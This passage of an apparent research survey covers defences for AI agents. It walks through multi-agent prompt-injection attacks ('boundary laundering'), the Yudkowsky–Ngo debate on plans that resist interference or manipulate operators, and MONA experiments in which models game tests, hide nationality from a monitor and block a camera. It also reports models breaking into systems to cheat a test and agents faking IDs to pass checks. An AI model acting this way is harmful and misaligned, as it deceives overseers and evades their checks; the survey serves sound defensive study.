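Many companies build assistants as teams of agents, in which an orchestrator talks to the user and specialists do jobs such as searching a database or sending messages. The orchestrator calls each specialist like a tool, and the specialist treats the orchestrator as its user. One injection can spread through the whole team. In *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), text planted in a public database made unprotected agents fetch private records and email them to an attacker. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

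Running CaMeL inside each agent stops this particular attack, because the planted text cannot add a query for private records to the database agent's plan. But in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues show that a team of protected agents can still be hijacked. In their example, the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The orchestrator's planner writes a plan like this:

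```
info    = database_agent("Fetch all information on the job applicants.")
summary = reader("Summarize this.", info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

An attacker has added a line to the database asking for the applicants' details to be sent to an outside email address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's reads this line, so the attack changes neither plan. But the last step of the orchestrator's plan joins the summary to an instruction and passes the result to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole message as a request from its user. In the test, which used GPT-5.2 in every role, this planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

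Every agent followed its own plan exactly, but text that the orchestrator had treated as untrusted became a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering.

### Why individual guarantees do not add up

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. They consider teams arranged as a tree, where every agent except the top one has one parent, and agents communicate only when a parent calls a child and the child answers. The team as a whole has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

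The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to be useful, in two respects:

1. For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
2. For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes it call one and then call the other with arguments that depend on the first result. The two may be the same tool, and a child agent counts as a tool.

Suppose a team has at least two agents, and one of them, A, has a tool with untrusted output, such as a web search. Because the team is a tree, A has a child or a parent.

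- Suppose A has a child, B. By the second assumption, some instruction makes A call the search and then give B an instruction that depends on the result. B's planner reads that instruction, so B's plan depends on untrusted data.
- Suppose A has a parent, P. By the first assumption, P can give A an instruction that makes it search and return the result. By the second, some request makes P do this and then call A again with an instruction that depends on A's first answer. A's second plan therefore depends on what its own search returned.

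In either case, some user request makes the team's plan depend on untrusted data, so the team lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it individually. The case with a parent is more surprising, because text that A's own planner was never allowed to read can hijack A after passing up to P and back.

The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, but not that users often make one. It also covers teams whose agents can put anything in their messages, and the fix is to restrict those messages.

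### A separate channel for data

The repaired design, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the instruction. It can write a plan that fetches `summary` at run time and passes it to Slack, but the planner never sees the text. This extends Willison's rule about variable names from a single agent to a team.

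Multi-CaMeL does not rely on the orchestrator to sort the two correctly, because the interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they move to another agent, so a policy about who may read a document can still apply there.

The security argument starts at the top of the tree, where the user's request fixes the orchestrator's plan, including every instruction it might give. Each instruction fixes the plan of the child agent that receives it, and so on down the tree, so the whole team follows one large plan that contains no untrusted text. Untrusted data can still select among the branches of that plan, so branch steering remains possible.

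This makes label tracking more important than it is for a single agent. A lone CaMeL agent has control-flow integrity even if its labels are wrong, because its planner never receives untrusted text. Multi-CaMeL relies on the labels to keep untrusted text out of the next planner's instructions. The flaw with untaken branches that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter therefore threatens control flow as well as secrecy. Multi-CaMeL does avoid the leak caused by repeated attempts, because it does not retry failed plans.

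### Attacks and task success in teams

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams by dividing its tools among two to four specialists under an orchestrator. They tested five models in each design, with 949 attacked runs per model and no policies switched on. The table gives percentages. "Each agent" means that every agent ran CaMeL separately.

| Model | Attacks succeeding: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
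|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% was nine attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator copied the text of a site into its instruction to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person.

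AgentDojo's attacks were not written to cross from one agent to another, so they barely test that weakness. The low count of nine attacks, and GPT-5.5's resistance to every attack without added protection, are therefore weak evidence that another layer is unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues also caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since a large public contest found successful attacks against every frontier model it included.

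They measured the drop in task success on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 impossible tasks, leaving 112. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

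They take this as a sign that the restrictions hamper more capable models less. But the average for the two strongest models combines very different results. With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, about as much as the average model. The trend is clearer on the adapted AgentDojo, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points under multi-CaMeL and the two strongest models lost about 17 to 21.

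Refusals make Fable 5's results harder to interpret. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized the setting as a test of prompt injection. That count must combine refusals from different designs, since Fable 5 completed more than half the tasks in each. On the 45 tasks it never refused, its success fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either CaMeL design. This is encouraging, but the margins of error are 8 to 11 points, and tasks that a model never refuses may not be typical. The refusals may also have made Fable 5 look harder to attack, because an agent cannot be hijacked during a task it refuses to start.

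Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. Some needed an extra step that became clear only after a tool returned its output. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the orchestrator's plan continued as if the answer were correct. These errors involved no attacker, and an ordinary agent would at least have had the chance to notice them.

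### Weaker planners and stricter rules

The drawbacks are greater still for small models, which many developers want to run on their own machines. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open models, most of them small, on the original single-agent AgentDojo. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against unprotected agents. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, while unprotected agents completed 59.4%, and they used an average of 93,700 tokens per run instead of 28,000.

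With eight of the models, the planner failed to write a usable program in more than 15% of runs, even after up to ten rounds of repair, and with one model it failed in 68%. CaMeL's policies were also switched on in these tests and probably account for some of the loss, since they roughly halved its success in the banking tests by Garby and colleagues. CaMeL is also slower than an unprotected agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that it averaged 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3, at least ten times as long as the unprotected agent.

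In CapLite, proposed by Xu and colleagues, the planner doesn't have to write a program, only list the actions that will change something, such as payments and messages, before any tool returns a result. Ordinary code then allows each action only if its important details, such as the recipient and the amount, appear word for word in the user's request. If a detail is missing, the system asks the user. The request to pay Acme's invoice doesn't include the account number, so the system would stop and ask, whether or not anyone had tampered with the number.

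None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. Under attack, it completed 29.0% of tasks, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL and 50.2% for unprotected agents, and it used fewer tokens than either. Nobody answered CapLite's questions in these tests, so every task that needed an answer counted as a failure. Unanswered questions caused only 8–12% of the failures on harmless tasks. Plans that left out a necessary action were a more common cause.

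CapLite comes close to meeting the requirements of the first of the four cases, a sound planner with a hijacked reader. Separating the planner from untrusted text can prevent attackers from adding actions, but only if the separation covers every planner in a team and the actions are more specific than a click. Preventing the misuse of planned actions also requires rules about the values they use. These rules may come from labels, limits on each branch or the user's own words. Even CapLite's rule doesn't check the body of a message, so a hijacked reader can still put a lie in an email to the right person.

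## Whether a plan is dangerous before anyone acts on it

The defences against prompt injection mostly assume that the planner is sound. If a misaligned planner has no tools, a person or another system has to carry out its plans, and researchers disagree about how much safety that adds.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated whether a plan is dangerous before anyone acts on it. They did so on a chat server run by Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ngo described a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what would make such a system safe. If it designs tiny machines built from proteins, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

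### The argument about search

Yudkowsky did not set out his reasoning in steps, and he asked readers not to call it his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular questions. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debate, restated parts of it, and Shah (2022) summarized it in a newsletter on AI alignment. Their versions combine into roughly this argument:

1. Some goals are hard, so a plan to reach them has to keep working when rivals, accidents and gaps in knowledge get in the way.
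2. The simplest way to find such a plan is to search for it: forecast what each candidate would lead to, look for ways around the obstacles, and keep the candidates that reach the target. A long list of shallow rules of thumb is unlikely to be enough.
3. For most targets, a plan works better if it gains resources and resists interference, including interference from the people who asked for it.
4. Developers select systems that find successful plans. This selection does not by itself make the plans aim at what the developers want.
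5. A plan has the same effects whether its author or someone else carries it out.
6. By default, therefore, a strong enough search produces dangerous plans, and moving execution elsewhere does not remove the danger.

The words "by default" are Yudkowsky's. In emails about a draft of the summary, he and Shah discussed a sentence predicting catastrophe unless people found a way to constrain the goals of plans. Yudkowsky objected that the sentence ruled out other solutions.

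Soares illustrated the argument with a technology start-up plan that succeeds almost every time someone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan would need ways to deal with competitors, perhaps including very good methods for analysing their psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan would be worrying even if no agent-like system had written it. Its steps would also have to support one another. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, has wasted an orange. Soares added that the mathematics of consistent plans doesn't determine which outcome a plan without such waste is directed toward.

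For his own illustration, Yudkowsky imagined a faulty time machine with no mind or desires. It outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them.

### Wentworth's list of plans

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument, which the forum writer Raemon paraphrased in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* In a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. This is true of the plans on the list before any agent has chosen one or acted on it.

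According to Wentworth, people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. But the number of possible plans is exponentially large, and the hard part is finding one that works and is also harmless. If a share *w* of all plans work, and a share *h* of those are harmless, someone reading plans at random would need to read on average

1 / (*w* × *h*)

plans to find a good one. If one plan in a million works and one in a thousand of those is harmless, that is a billion plans.

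However, no real planner picks at random from all possible plans. A language model starts from what people have written, so its plans for curing cancer will mention laboratories and clinical trials, and a much larger share of them may be harmless. Wentworth's conclusion therefore also requires that selecting harder for success moves a planner away from familiar human plans and towards dangerous ones. This is plausible for a planner trained intensively on results, but less so for one that mostly imitates people.

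### A planner with no stake in its plans

Ngo replied that a planner need not want anyone to carry out its plans. Given a situation and a goal, it could output a plan that leads from one to the other, even if the situation is imaginary. It would have to reason about consequences, but it would not choose its words for their consequences. There are two ways to score a plan *p*:

A(*p*) = the value of what happens if someone carries out *p*

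B(*p*) = the value of what happens if someone reads *p*

A planner that maximizes A has no reason to deceive its readers, while one that maximizes B may have a reason. Much of the argument over Karnofsky's tool AI depended on the same distinction. Human institutions already partly separate planning from wanting. *Decomposing Agency* divides agency into goals, planning capacity, situational awareness and the capacity to implement plans, and cites management consulting as an existing example of this division.

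Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce one. Evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it explicitly, and training a model on imaginary problems might likewise produce a planner that cares about more than those problems. He also argued that a plan that would kill the planner's operators in an imaginary situation might kill them in the real one. And he said the planner would be "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing", because it would become dangerous without any internal change if someone gave it the real world as its imaginary situation.

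A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* found this last argument shallow. A loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, but a good account of guns explains which operations are deadly and why. The criticism is fair, since the split is meant to control the one line that runs the plan. That line matters only if something is wrong with the plan, and a plan isn't bad just because it is easy to run.

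Another commenter in the same discussion raised a more serious problem. Suppose a new planner does maximize A, and some of its plans begin by manipulating the operator. The operator notices and corrects the system to discourage such plans. After enough corrections, the planner's outputs depend on how people react to them, so the developers have unintentionally moved it from A towards B. LawZero's rule against selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers would forbid these corrections, but developers normally improve products this way.

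Ngo's reply therefore rules out a planner that manipulates its readers, as long as nobody trains the planner on their reactions. The plan itself could still be harmful, because the argument about search does not depend on what the planner wants. To prevent that harm, Ngo also needs the people who receive the plan to recognize it.

Shah argued that a plan the system only states can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads. This raises the level of intelligence at which planners become fatal, and Shah saw a real chance that it would raise that level enough to help. Yudkowsky disagreed. He saw no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, and he thought a system that produced weaker plans would be practically useless.

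### Scoring plans on more than their results

Developers could also select plans for properties other than their outcomes. Ngo suggested systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to the user. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems could exist, but expected that constraining plans in this way would weaken the planner's reasoning about consequences. He also thought that the first AGI would probably not have such constraints.

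Soares used the laser to explain the difficulty. A good plan adapts when fog or mirrors get in the way. A person who tries to stop or redirect the plan is also an obstacle, so developers would need a plan that overcomes every kind of obstacle except this one. Soares called this "a very unnatural sort of object". Yet people make plans like this all the time. A builder works around bad weather and late deliveries but stops if the client cancels the job. It is less clear whether a much more capable planner would learn the same exception, because builders also stop for fear of being sued.

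Ngo also considered limiting the planner to short, high-level plans, which would leave little room for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is perfectly safe, but its plan is useless because it took no work to find. He argued that a system must understand many complicated things to find a valuable plan, even a short one, and that the danger comes from that understanding.

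Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that could design such tiny machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that its thinking would divide neatly into a good part and a bad part.

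In Drexler's open agency model, the planner's influence is also limited because people discard most of what it proposes. *The Open Agency Model* points out that language models already work this way, in that they produce varied outputs, most of which go unused. This is a good answer to anyone who pictures people accepting or refusing a single plan. But people can choose only from the plans they are offered, and if nearly every plan that works is harmful, they will give up before they find a good one. How much discarding plans helps therefore depends on the same unknown share, *h*, as Wentworth's argument.

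### How hard the task has to be

A commenter on Raemon's post, evidently Ngo, tested Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs search through the consequences of moves without harming anyone. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. So we can't tell from the structure alone whether the argument holds for curing cancer.

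Another commenter proposed that a safe system could do a task that was easy enough or isolated enough from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard.

Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky would not necessarily disagree, because he had said in the debate that a system might plausibly become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming an agent. He expected more danger from science, where a system has to model the real world, plan experiments and produce results that people can understand and judge.

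Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how closely abilities are linked. Yudkowsky compared planning to driving, in that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that. Ngo argued that evolution had shaped people strongly for gaining power and hardly at all for science, so an AI trained on science could surpass people at science while remaining comparatively bad at taking over the world. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less generality than people had expected. The strongest models of 2026 can both do mathematics and work as agents, which fits Yudkowsky's comparison, but developers trained them for both, so this is weak evidence that one ability brings the other.

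Each side's argument therefore depends on which tasks matter. Yudkowsky was discussing what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. A plan to pay Acme's invoice needs no such power, so his argument gives little reason to fear the planner that writes it. Ngo's argument requires that enough valuable work, such as alignment research, be possible below the dangerous level. Neither could show where that level is, and Yudkowsky said he was not sure he could explain how he knew.

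The argument also needs a reason to expect the search to pursue a bad goal. Its fourth step is only that selecting for success does not determine the goal. Shah pointed out that reasoning about consequences is frightening only if it serves a bad goal, and thought there was a fair chance that the goal would be good enough even without much work on alignment.

### Soares's objection to dividing the work

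If a single planner may be dangerous, developers might divide its work among several systems so that none does enough to be a threat. Soares objected to this idea in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, using an imagined conversation with Drexler that he warned might misrepresent Drexler's views. He argued that if the parts lack the heart of intelligence, they are too weak to matter, and if one of them has enough of it, that part contains the whole alignment problem. He thought the proposal avoided the central problem instead of solving it, and he expected undivided systems to improve quickly and end the world before people working with divided ones could prevent it.

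Drexler answered that this confuses two arguments. His argument allows for superintelligent parts. He claims that collusion between them is fragile under conditions that developers can easily arrange. He therefore accepts that one part may contain a dangerous intelligence, but denies that it can do much harm without help from the others.

Dividing the work between a planner and an executor helps against a misaligned planner only if some other part of the system can recognize a bad plan and stop it. The planner does not need to collude with an executor that simply follows instructions. A very capable planner may also write plans that no weaker part can judge.

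Dalrymple gave a different answer for the Open Agency Architecture, which concentrates the intelligence in the part that searches for plans. People direct that part with formal specifications and check its plans against them. Dalrymple accepted that this avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. Dalrymple saw the design as a compromise for when time is short.

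### What the planner learns from its reward

Whether a planner's aims are wrong depends partly on how its developers trained it. Suppose they give it no tools, pass each of its plans to an executor, measure the result and reward the planner when the result is good. The planner's reward then depends on the executor, the people involved and the test that produces the score. If some wording makes a human executor less likely to ask questions, and the score rises, training reinforces that wording. It also reinforces steps that make the test easier to pass. The planner learns to aim at the results of execution, much as an agent does, even though it never acts.

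Developers could instead reward a plan for how good it looks before anyone carries it out. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* saw a dilemma in this. If developers reward plans that sound likely to succeed, they get plans that sound effective but include unacceptable steps. If they reward only plans that look acceptable, they encourage the planner to manipulate whoever reads them.

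*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that accepts the second risk to try to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that depends on at least two steps working together. Shah, who had summarized the debate, is the paper's senior author.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes a model at step *i* to maximize the rewards for that step and all later ones:

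rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The model can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that seem useful to the overseer. The overseer can be a person, another model or a written rule, as long as its approval does not depend on what happened after the step.

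Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It might therefore still mislead the overseer about the step it is taking, but it gains nothing by setting up a trick for later.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In the two settings that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step could also reinforce the first.

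In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it received lower scores in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they told the model it was a "bad programmer", which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

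In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to approve or reject the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time, so the model could score higher by secretly conveying the nationality in the rewritten text.

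Ordinary training taught the model to use applicants' nationality in its decisions. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model wrote favourably about the Welsh applicant's finances but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

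Gemini concealed nationality even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. This suggests that the monitor did not cause the concealment. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that training built on this tendency.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the agent to do the task and short enough to prevent cheating.

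Another test on the loan task comes closest to a planner with a separate executor. The researchers kept MONA's short horizon but based the approval for the rewritten application on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The two models could not develop a code together because the frozen model was not learning. But the model in training still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions reflected that tone. Giving the decision to another model did not prevent this because the reward for the first step still depended on the result.

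### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The loss is smaller when the overseer has good foresight, but if the overseer gains that foresight by observing results, the original problem returns. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

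| How the overseer judges a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The model learns only plans that the overseer could have completed |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the model continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a trick will pay off without revealing that it is a trick |
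| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | The model may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| Lets the model finish the task in reality | This is the same as ordinary training |

The experiments used the second method. The first two methods rely on the overseer's foresight, and the last four show how easily results can return to the training signal. This happens, for example, when a company scores its planner's proposals by how similar proposals turned out last month.

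In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they expected developers to detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The case for waiting to use MONA has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to cheat on a test. Such behaviour takes many steps, and MONA would remove the incentive to learn it during training.

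MONA removes only this incentive. A model may already have picked up other aims, and developers who try to give it a stable character may find that the character cheats for its own reasons. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

This last limit matters a great deal for designs such as CaMeL, because MONA would treat the planner's whole program as one step, even if it were as long as CaMeL-NOVA's. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so developers would have to divide a program that long into parts and approve each one separately.

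## Checking a plan before it runs

When a planner writes its whole program in advance, as CaMeL's does, other software can inspect the program before it runs. An ordinary agent chooses one action at a time, so there is no full program to inspect. CaMeL's own policies run at each tool call, so if a plan breaks a rule on its tenth step, the earlier steps may already have sent emails and moved files.

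An advance check examines the actions in a plan and doesn't depend on the planner's honesty, so it can catch a harmful step whether the planner included it by mistake or on purpose. Messages hidden in a plan's wording are a separate problem.

### What software can check

Without running the plan for paying Acme's invoice, a program can do four things:

- It can list the tools in the plan and reject the plan if any are not on the permitted list, such as one that forwards mail.
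- It can check limits on arguments. Nobody knows the amount until the reader has seen the invoice, but the program can require the plan to test `amount <= 5000` before it pays.
- It can check the order of steps, for example that the plan looks up the supplier in the company's records before every payment.
- It can calculate the most that the plan could spend.

For the last check, the program adds up the payment limits along each path through the plan and takes the largest total:

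worst case = max over paths *p* of (sum of the payment limits on *p*)

If one branch makes two payments of up to $5,000 and another makes one of up to $8,000, the plan can spend at most $10,000. A loop needs a limit on how many times it can repeat, or the total has no upper bound. Like CaMeL's policies, these checks are of little use for a plan made up of clicks.

### How Soteria verifies a plan

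*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) checks both the whole plan and each tool call. The system starts from a specification, a precise statement of what an agent must and must not do. A language model reads a company's policy document and tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of formal statement. A tool's contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards, and a policy rule restricts the sequence of calls. People then compare the drafts with the policy clause by clause and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

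One airline rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer has not already flown part of it. In slightly simplified notation:

∀ *c* ∈ Cancel, ∃ *d* ∈ NoFlown: *d* comes before *c*, concerns the same reservation and returns true

In words, every cancellation needs an earlier check of the same reservation, and that check must have found no flown flights.

The planner then writes a plan in a small language made up of states, tool calls and conditions. It can also use ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, which Soteria has already verified. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation and the planner writes this:

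```
reservation = look_up("RES123")
hours = hours_since(reservation.booked)
if hours <= 24:
    cancel("RES123")
else:
    refuse()
```

Before anything runs, a program verifier called Dafny examines every path through the plan. For each state *s*, it keeps a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything that could be true when the plan gets there. It uses this formula to check two properties:

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⟹ *P*

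Σ(*s*) ⟹ *g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ

The first line means that whenever the plan reaches *s* and takes the branch with condition *g*, the next tool's requirements *P* hold. The second means that at least one branch is always open, so the plan can't get stuck. The example passes this test because its branch conditions, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", cover every case.

Dafny also keeps a log of the calls on each path and requires every policy rule to hold at the end of every path. The example fails here because the path that cancels the reservation contains no check for flown flights. The planner is told which rule failed and has up to eight attempts to repair the plan. If none passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified version.

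The executor is a language model, and it sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. It can still call any tool, so a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break the rules. The executor can then look in the plan for another option. In a stricter mode, it can take only the steps in the plan.

### What the tests measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and other software. They compared it with an unprotected agent and three systems that check calls only during execution. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without breaking a rule.

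| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

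Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

The rise in completed tasks is more informative. On the retail tasks, the unprotected Opus agent often gathered everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It took the expected action in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. Soteria's plan specified which action to take and when, so part of the gain came from having a clear plan, verified or not. On Toolathlon, the unprotected Opus agent completed more tasks than Soteria if rule-breaking is ignored, 30.2% compared with 18.6%. Many of the rules there are good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it, so breaking one does not always cause harm.

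The size of the gain also depends on the setup. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three repairs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria also costs more to run in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. With Opus, Soteria cost about $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 for the unprotected agent.

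Still, the results are encouraging compared with those of an earlier study of customer-service agents, in which blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this result the "verifier tax" in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. The blocked agents tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a login check. Soteria gives a blocked agent a legitimate route to try instead.

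He and colleagues also tested the parts of Soteria separately. With GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with an unverified plan broke 13 rules across the 50 airline tasks. Verifying the plan reduced this to 10, and only the monitor brought it to zero. With Gemini, verification reduced the count from 27 to 24. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so the executor's departures from its plan probably explain most of the remaining violations.

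### Agents that depart from their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that such departures are common. The researchers had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the context. A program compared the actions with the plan and counted a run as faithful if every step it could match appeared in the planned order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

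| Benchmark | Faithful runs, range across three models |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12–25% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 42–68% |

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline comes from the measure, since a long plan has more steps to miss. The percentages are also approximate. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly with each other, and about as weakly with the program.

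Because the agent may depart from the plan, a reviewer who checks the plan learns little about what the agent will do. A departure may be sensible, for instance when the agent discovers something the planner did not expect. Oota and colleagues also tested executors whose code enforces the structure of the plan. With one model, DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. However, the executor that reached 92% runs several candidate plans and keeps the best result, which isn't possible when actions have permanent effects.

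The executor most like CaMeL's interpreter follows one plan without replanning, and it completed 56% of those tasks. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it did at least as well as an agent that treated its plan as advice. So enforcing the plan usually reduced performance little, if at all, on these tasks.

### Checking what must eventually happen

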